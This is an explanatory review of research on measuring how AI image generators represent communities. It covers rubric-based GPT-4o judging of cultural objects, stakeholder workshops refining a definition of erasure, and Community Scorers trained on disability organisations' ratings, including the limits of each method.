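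A judge can reach high agreement on a criterion without being able to detect violations. The judge agreed with the researcher 98% of the time about whether canes had white sections, but all 50 canes did, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. It agreed 84% of the time about whether the pits in the pallanguzhi boards were big enough to hold several pieces, but it accepted every board, including the eight with pits that were too small. Researchers should therefore report how many violations a judge catches as well as how often it agrees.

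Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the rubrics. A second researcher, who had not taken part in the workshops, also applied them. For the guide cane, this researcher agreed with the rubric's main author on only 64% of the pictures, less often than GPT-4o did. The researcher had taken "sections that are a white color" to mean at least two sections, while one was enough for the author. For the Kasavu sari, the researcher thought "heavy embellishments" ruled out any embellishment. The author remembered that participants had accepted decoration in the woven gold border and objected only to extra decoration on the body of the sari.

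Clearer wording and example pictures could fix such problems for human checkers and perhaps for the judge. But for each of the other five objects, the colleague agreed with the author on 88% to 100% of the pictures, more often than GPT-4o did. Vague wording therefore cannot explain all of the judge's errors. Johnson and colleagues did not try to improve the judge's instructions. A more recent model may read braille better, but researchers would have to compare its verdicts with human ones again before trusting it.

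### Whether the rubrics reflect the communities

Even a perfect judge would only apply the rubric as written. The rubrics matched the majority workshop verdict for over 80% of the pictures, but this was their only test, and it was weak because the same verdicts had shaped them. Nobody from the workshops rated the 300 new pictures.

The match also hides that the rubrics were stricter than the participants. If "needs improvement" counts as acceptance, the majority accepted about 19 of the 64 workshop pictures of the four Indian objects, but only about 10 met the rubrics. The mridangam rubric rejected all 16 pictures, including the two that most participants had accepted, and so matched the majority on 88% of them. The rubrics may be stricter partly because a picture must meet every criterion, so a slightly wrong drum fails just as a different instrument does. People from Tamil Nadu might therefore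 accept more than the 10% of new mridangam pictures that passed.

A majority verdict simplifies participants' views. They disagreed on about a third of the workshop pictures and about 63% of the pallanguzhi pictures. Dropping disputed features from a rubric can leave out minority views and hide a pattern across a generator's pictures. For example, the guide cane rubric doesn't mention red tape, so a generator that put it on every cane could still pass, even though its pictures would seem to show that every cane user is deaf as well as blind.

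The rubrics also cover objects, not whole scenes, so a picture of a frightened, isolated person holding a perfect guide cane would pass. They mostly cover incorrectness and specificity, two of the five criteria that Qadri and colleagues found in South Asia. Johnson and colleagues kept the participants' reasons as headings, but a picture can satisfy every item under a heading and still have connotations that the participants would dislike.

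Finally, each rubric applies to one object in one place. Johnson and colleagues expect that people in Tanzania, for example, might want different criteria for a guide cane. Six rubrics took 27 participants to produce, and a company would need to cover thousands of communities and far more subjects. Reusing the two shared concerns, function and recognisability, could shorten later workshops, but each community would still need to supply the details.

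### Testing a definition of erasure

Stakeholders, the people who use a system or are affected by it, can also revise a definition that experts have already written. Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) took this approach with Corvi and colleagues' definition of erasure in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*. That definition covers only language and includes 12 patterns, such as denying that a group has suffered.

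The researchers held six two-hour workshops in New York with 23 people in total. Participants first described relevant experiences before hearing the word "erasure", then defined the term and wrote their own examples. Next they sorted sentences into "erasure", "harmful but not erasure" and "not harmful". They then saw the experts' definition, annotated and criticised it, and finally discussed longer scenarios. This order let participants form their own ideas before the experts' wording could influence them.

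Much of what participants said supported the definition. One had identified as Taiwanese and been told "you're a Chinese guy", which fits the pattern of failing to recognise a group. Other comments showed where the definition was unclear. Corvi and colleagues count excluding a group as erasure, but participants did not think limiting an event to women erased anyone. They did see erasure when the event's announcement added that trans women should make their own spaces, because this implied that trans women are not women.

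Participants also described forms of erasure that the definition missed. One was failing to credit a culture for what it created, as when a company sells the Chinese game of mahjong to white customers as the company's own invention. Another appears only across many outputs. A single love story about a man and a woman erases nobody, but one participant said it would be erasure if the system assumed a man and a woman "even after prompting 100 times".

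The researchers still decided what to do with these comments. They proposed adding uncredited contributions to the definition. They were more hesitant about participants' complaint that labels such as "anti-vaxxer" erase people, because these labels refer to political positions, not marginalised groups. One researcher who had helped write the original definition advised on whether apparent gaps were real or misunderstandings, but did not take part in the coding to avoid biasing it.

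The sample was also narrow. The participants all attended workshops in one city and leaned politically liberal, and about half used AI in their work. When they saw the experts' definition, they tended to say it looked reasonable, so Nguyen and colleagues advise facilitators to ask directly what is missing. That tendency is a good reason to be cautious about asking communities to check model-written rubrics.

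Nguyen and colleagues stopped before operationalisation, so they have no scores and cannot show that the revisions would make a measure more accurate. Johnson and colleagues produced a working instrument, but only by choosing narrow subjects and removing disputes. For a broad concept such as erasure, the disputes are often about where the concept ends, and removing them would leave only the obvious cases.

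The two methods could be combined. For instance, participants in the cane workshops could have sorted pictures with red tape into "wrong", "acceptable" and "acceptable only for a deafblind person". The rubric could then have included a conditional rule for the tape, just as the snake boat rubric has rules for the oarsmen that don't apply if the boat is empty.

Patterns across many outputs would need a different kind of rubric. If every picture of an Indian couple showed a man and a woman, each picture would still pass a checklist for single pictures. A rubric for a set of 100 pictures could include a count of same-sex couples, but the community would have to decide how many are enough.

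## Training a scoring model on a community's ratings

A rubric can't include judgements that people can't put into words, such as the "vibe" that bothered some South Asian participants. To use such judgements, researchers can ask someone from the community to give each picture an overall rating, then train a model to predict how that person would rate new pictures.

In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), researchers from Microsoft and three other institutions used community ratings to train scoring models for three disability organisations and called them Community Scorers. The scorers are meant to measure preferred representation, which the researchers define as how a community wishes to be portrayed in visual media.

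### Building a Community Library

An organisation has to work out its preferences before anyone can measure them. The three organisations had already done this in a three-month project with Thieme and colleagues, in which each organisation produced a Community Library of about 400 photographs, with notes on why each photograph is a good depiction. Thieme and colleagues worked with advocacy organisations because these have a defined membership and their own ways of settling disagreements. The researchers also wanted to avoid assuming that everyone with the same disability shares an identity. For example, blind people in Kenya may use different devices from blind people in the United States, and may want the world to see different things.

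A project leader from each organisation spent three days a week on the work, which had five steps:

1. **Pinboard.** The leader chose about ten pictures that represented the community well and explained why.
2. **Magazine.** The leader arranged the main themes as a cover and feature pages, which encouraged them to think about how outsiders would see the pictures.
3. **Consultation.** The leader discussed the themes with other people in the organisation.
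4. **Collection.** The leader gathered photographs from members, archives and new shoots, and sorted them into three to five themes with sub-themes.
5. **Annotation.** For each photograph, the leader wrote why it was a good depiction and marked up to five important people, animals or objects. GPT-4o then turned the photograph and the explanation into a prompt.

| Organisation | Size | People consulted | Groups absent |
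|---|---|---|---|
| Vision impairment, Kenya | Over 3,000 learners | 16 at a workshop, then more than 50 on field trips | Rural members and younger children, at the workshop |
| Short stature, Kenya | Over 600 members | 57 in interviews | Elderly members |
| Dwarfism, United States | Over 7,500 members | 5 board members, then 18 board members and committee chairs | LGBTQ members |

The libraries differ even where their themes have the same name. All three organisations chose work as a theme. The American leader showed people with dwarfism doing ordinary jobs, while the Kenyan leader for people of short stature emphasised achievement, for example by showing a politician. Both Kenyan organisations made education central, and the American one gave more space to family and celebration.

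Some choices required negotiation. At the Nairobi workshop for people with vision impairments, participants feared that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes, but they also worried about ignoring rural members, none of whom were there. The leader proposed asking those members. On later visits he was surprised to meet many farmers with vision impairments, and he added farming as a sub-theme with 13 photographs.

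### From finding faults to stating a preference

Thieme and colleagues began by asking for good photographs rather than for faults in generated pictures, partly to spare people from explaining their own marginalisation. This also revealed preferences that a list of errors would have missed. For example, the Kenyan organisation wanted to show blind students with their hands on a braille device, learning alongside sighted classmates. A picture of a blind student alone with a correctly drawn device might contain no faults and still not match that preference.

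The leaders still defined good pictures partly by contrast with bad ones, but they were the ones who decided when to bring up a stereotype. One chose a photograph of footballers of short stature because it challenges the assumption that dwarfism prevents people from playing competitive sport.

Preferred representation also differs from accurate representation. An organisation may want more pictures of politicians and scientists than a random sample of its members would include, because it hopes to change what employers and teachers expect. But the American leader did not want every picture to be hopeful. She said some should show strangers staring at people with dwarfism, since this is part of the community's experience. The Pakistani workshop participants also disagreed about whether pictures should be flattering or realistic.

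### Rating 300 generated pictures

A Community Library contains only real photographs that the organisation likes, so a model could not learn from it what a bad generated picture looks like. The researchers therefore generated 300 pictures for each organisation. They drew 100 prompts at random from its library, spread evenly across the themes, and added to each prompt the objects that the leader had marked and the region, as in "The scene is in Kenya." They then made one picture per prompt with each of Imagen 4 Ultra, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, which they chose because their pictures varied in quality.

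The leader then gave each picture a single rating from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The researchers had first tried asking leaders which of two pictures was better, but the leaders found many comparisons too difficult. For example, one picture might make a disabled adult look like a child while another left out the disability. Leaders also struggled to rate representation separately from image quality.

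An overall rating lets a leader weigh faults against one another. The leader for the Kenyan vision-impairment organisation would give a high rating to a respectful picture of a student using a device in an inclusive classroom, even if the device was imperfectly drawn. A picture with one wrong detail fails under the rubrics by Johnson and colleagues. The drawback of an overall rating is that a developer who sees a score of 2 cannot tell whether the problem is the classroom, the device or a deformed hand.

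The researchers used 70% of the ratings to train Phi-4-Multimodal, a fairly small language model that also accepts pictures, and the other 30% to choose the best version. The model receives a picture, its prompt and a short description of the community, and returns a score from 1 to 5. Its agreement with the leader improved little beyond about 300 ratings. One organisation supplied fewer, and the researchers describe its scoring model as unreliable.

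### Agreement on new pictures

To test the scorers, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts for each organisation, such as "A blind person cooking", and ran them through the same three generators. The same leaders each rated 90 to 120 of the new pictures. The table gives Kendall's tau between each measure's ranking of the pictures and the leader's, where 0 is no better than chance.

| Measure | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, United States |
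|---|---|---|---|
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| CAIRE | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| HPSv2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Phi-4 without the training | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

Excluding ties, the scorers ranked about 61%, 68% and 75% of picture pairs in the same order as the leader. CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, agreed with the leader on 51% to 57%. Phi-4 did no better than chance before it was trained on the leaders' ratings, so the improvement came from those ratings.

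The scorers' lead over LLaVAScore, the strongest standard measure overall, is less certain. LLaVAScore uses a multimodal model to rate how well a picture matches its text. The differences in tau were 0.07, 0.15 and 0.16, with p-values of 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two measures were equally good. Running three tests makes a low p-value by chance more likely, so the researchers applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. None of the three p-values is below the resulting threshold of 0.017.

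The scorers did better in all three comparisons, and about 100 pictures per organisation is a small sample, so a real but modest advantage is plausible. The researchers write in their abstract that the scorers align "significantly better" than widely used measures, but the significant results they report come from comparisons with the untrained model. For the Kenyan vision-impairment organisation, CAIRE, a measure of cultural relevance, came closer to the scorer's result than LLaVAScore did.

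LLaVAScore may do fairly well because leaders also care whether a picture matches its prompt. Thieme and colleagues found, for instance, that leaders rated pictures lower when a teacher did not look like a teacher. A general measure can detect such failures without information about the community.

The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because its pictures came from the generators used in training. The results therefore do not show how the scorers would handle a newer generator with different faults. Researchers, not members, wrote the test prompts. Those for the Kenyan vision-impairment organisation included "A blind cowboy riding on the plain" and a piano tuner travelling to work with a guide dog, which its members seem unlikely to have suggested. That organisation's scorer had the lowest agreement, although the prompts are only one possible reason.

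### Filtering a batch of pictures

A company could use a scorer to decide which pictures to show users. The researchers simulated this by keeping every test picture that scored 4 or 5. They counted pictures the leader had rated 4 or 5 as good and those rated 1 or 2 as bad. Depending on the organisation, the filter kept 69% to 90% of the good pictures and 20% to 50% of the bad ones.

Suppose a generator produces 100 good and 100 bad pictures. The reported ranges allow these extremes:

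| Good pictures kept | Bad pictures kept | Share of kept pictures that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | 82% |
| 69 | 20 | 78% |
| 90 | 50 | 64% |
| 69 | 50 | 58% |

Without a filter, half the pictures that users see would be bad. With it, between 18% and 42% would be, and the company would also discard 10 to 31 of the 100 good pictures. The result depends heavily on what share of the generator's pictures are good. If only 20 of the 200 were good, the filter would keep 14 to 18 of them along with 36 to 90 bad ones, so most of the pictures users saw would still be bad.

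The scorer let through significantly fewer bad pictures than the untrained model for all three organisations. The untrained model was a weak baseline, because it kept 95% to 100% of all pictures. A filter based on LLaVAScore would have been a harder test.

Like a rubric for single pictures, the filter would pass a generator that produced the same well-drawn picture of a classroom for every prompt about blind Kenyans. The researchers say diversity needs a separate measure.

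### How consistent one leader is

A scorer cannot be expected to predict ratings that the leader would not repeat. The researchers therefore asked the leader for the Kenyan vision-impairment organisation to rate some of the pictures again six months later. They measured agreement between the two rounds with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered ratings:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the ratings ÷ average squared difference expected by chance)

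Suppose a leader first rates five pictures 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and later rates them 3, 2, 1, 4 and 5. Two ratings changed by two points each, so the average squared difference is (4 + 4) ÷ 5, or 1.6. Pairing the first and second ratings at random would give an average of 4, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1.6 ÷ 4, or 0.6. If the later ratings had been 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5, two ratings would have changed by only one point each, and weighted kappa would be 0.9. Ordinary kappa would be 0.5 in both cases because it ignores the size of a change.

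The leader's agreement with his own earlier ratings was moderate (0.54), and most changes were of one point. The researchers looked at examples and concluded that he had mostly become more observant. For instance, he noticed a blindfold he had missed the first time. If so, the scorer was trained on his less careful ratings.

The scorer's weighted kappa with the leader was 0.24, less than half the 0.54 between the leader's own two rounds of ratings. A better model could therefore probably agree with him much more closely on the same ratings, and could even exceed 0.54. If his two rounds differed only through random slips, a model that had learned his stable view perfectly could reach about 0.73, the square root of 0.54, because only his ratings would contain slips.

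For the other two organisations, the scorers reached 0.46 (Kenya) and 0.44 (United States), but those leaders did not repeat any ratings. Only one member of each organisation rated the pictures, so the 0.54 measures how closely one man's repeat ratings matched his first ones, not how far other blind Kenyans would agree with him.

### One person's authority to rate

The researchers defend the use of one rater by citing *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), which distinguishes three roles for people who rate AI output. Raters may extend the designers' judgement by rating as the designers would, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or have the authority to decide how a system should behave. The researchers place the leaders in the third role. On this view, the leaders decide on the community's behalf, somewhat as delegates do, so their ratings need not match the average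 member's.

There are good practical reasons to have the leaders do the rating. They had spent months discussing pictures with members, who can hold them to account in a way nobody can with an anonymous crowdworker. They could also settle questions that averaging several people's ratings would leave unclear. A model can probably learn more easily from 300 ratings by one person than from 60 each by five people with different standards.

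But Coyne's argument gives the leaders less support than the researchers suggest. He finds it implausible that a lone annotator has authority merely by being an annotator. He thinks raters can acquire authority if they are a random or representative selection of the population, and that a group has a stronger claim to it than an individual. The three leaders, however, volunteered for the project. *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of them belonged to the disability community they represented, and that all three made the final decisions about their datasets.

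A leader could still have authority because members agreed to delegate it, and Coyne lists consent among the grounds for authority. The consultations are some evidence that members agreed to this for the libraries. They are weaker evidence for the ratings, because members discussed themes and photographs, and the leader then judged 300 generated pictures alone. In the American organisation, those consulted were board members and committee chairs, not ordinary members.

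The main risk is that one person's view becomes fixed in software. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation and argues that disagreement between raters is information that researchers too often discard as noise. When a researcher averages several people's ratings of a picture, someone can later check the separate ratings for disagreement, which is impossible with a single rater. Suppose a rural member would rate a picture of a blind farmer 5 and a Nairobi professional would rate it 2. If the leader is the only rater, the scoring model learns only the leader's rating, and a company that uses the model can't tell from its scores that people would disagree.

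Views also change, as the leader's own standards did within six months. A scorer keeps applying the old ones until someone collects new ratings.

The easiest improvement would be to have four or five other members, including people from the groups absent from the consultations, rate 50 of the same pictures. If they agreed with the leader about as well as he agreed with himself, there would be a much stronger case for relying on one rater. If there were a clear split between groups, such as town and country members, the organisation could train two scorers or report both views. Some newer projects already involve more people. Microsoft's *Why better AI starts with the people it often misses* describes how the prosthetics maker Ottobock formed a group of people with upper and lower limb differences to choose photographs and assess generated pictures. Branding in Asia's *Community-Built Image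 Libraries to Improve AI Representation* reports that Ottobock has since released its library publicly.

### Pictures the leaders did not see

Before the leaders rated anything, disability experts on the research team removed pictures they considered clearly offensive. These included pictures that were sexual or violent, showed deformed bodies, left out the disability entirely, or added demeaning details such as a blindfold on a blind person or pointed ears on a person with dwarfism. The researchers ran each prompt up to ten times to get an acceptable picture. If all ten attempts failed, they used one of the ten at random, as long as it was not sexual or violent.

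This protected the leaders from potentially upsetting material, but it left the scorers with few examples of the worst pictures to learn from. The researchers warn that they have not validated the scorers for detecting extreme harms. A scorer might give a picture of a bearded elf a 1, or it might give it a 4 because the background is a pleasant classroom. A company would therefore need another filter before the scorer, and the filtering results apply only to pictures that have passed such a filter.

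The removal also limits the community's control, because outsiders decided which pictures were too offensive to rate, including what counts as leaving out a disability. The ratings also do not show how often the three generators produce bad pictures, since the worst ones had been replaced.

### The cost for thousands of communities

Training each scorer took only about two to three and a half hours on a single graphics processor, but the leaders had to give far more time. Three days a week for three months is about 39 working days, so 1,000 communities would need about 39,000 days from their leaders, or roughly 170 years of full-time work. This estimate excludes the time of the members who were consulted, the people who took or donated 400,000 photographs, and the researchers who supported each organisation.

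Some of this work may be unnecessary for the scorer. Researchers could test this by training a second scorer on 300 ratings of pictures made from ordinary prompts. If it agreed with the leader as well as the first scorer did, a community that only wanted a scorer could skip the library. But the library is also where members argue about how they want to appear, and without it the leader would have a weaker claim to speak for them.

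Each organisation owns its library and can remove a photograph if the person in it withdraws consent, according to Microsoft's *A new approach to AI data puts communities in charge*. Choksi and colleagues helped the three organisations write licences that prohibit uses they object to, but the organisations' leaders still worried about how to enforce the licences.

Many groups could not take part in this way, whatever the funding, because the method requires an organisation with members, a leader they trust and a way of settling disputes. Adivasi villagers or queer Pakistanis may have no such organisation, or several that disagree. Microsoft also still offers the library software only to selected organisations.

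A company with thousands of scorers would also have to choose which one to apply. If a user asks for "a person with dwarfism at work" and names no country, the Kenyan and American scorers may give their highest ratings to different pictures. Whichever scorer the company applies sets the cultural default. The company could avoid this by showing some of each scorer's highly rated pictures and letting the user choose, as workshop participants suggested for pictures of breakfast.
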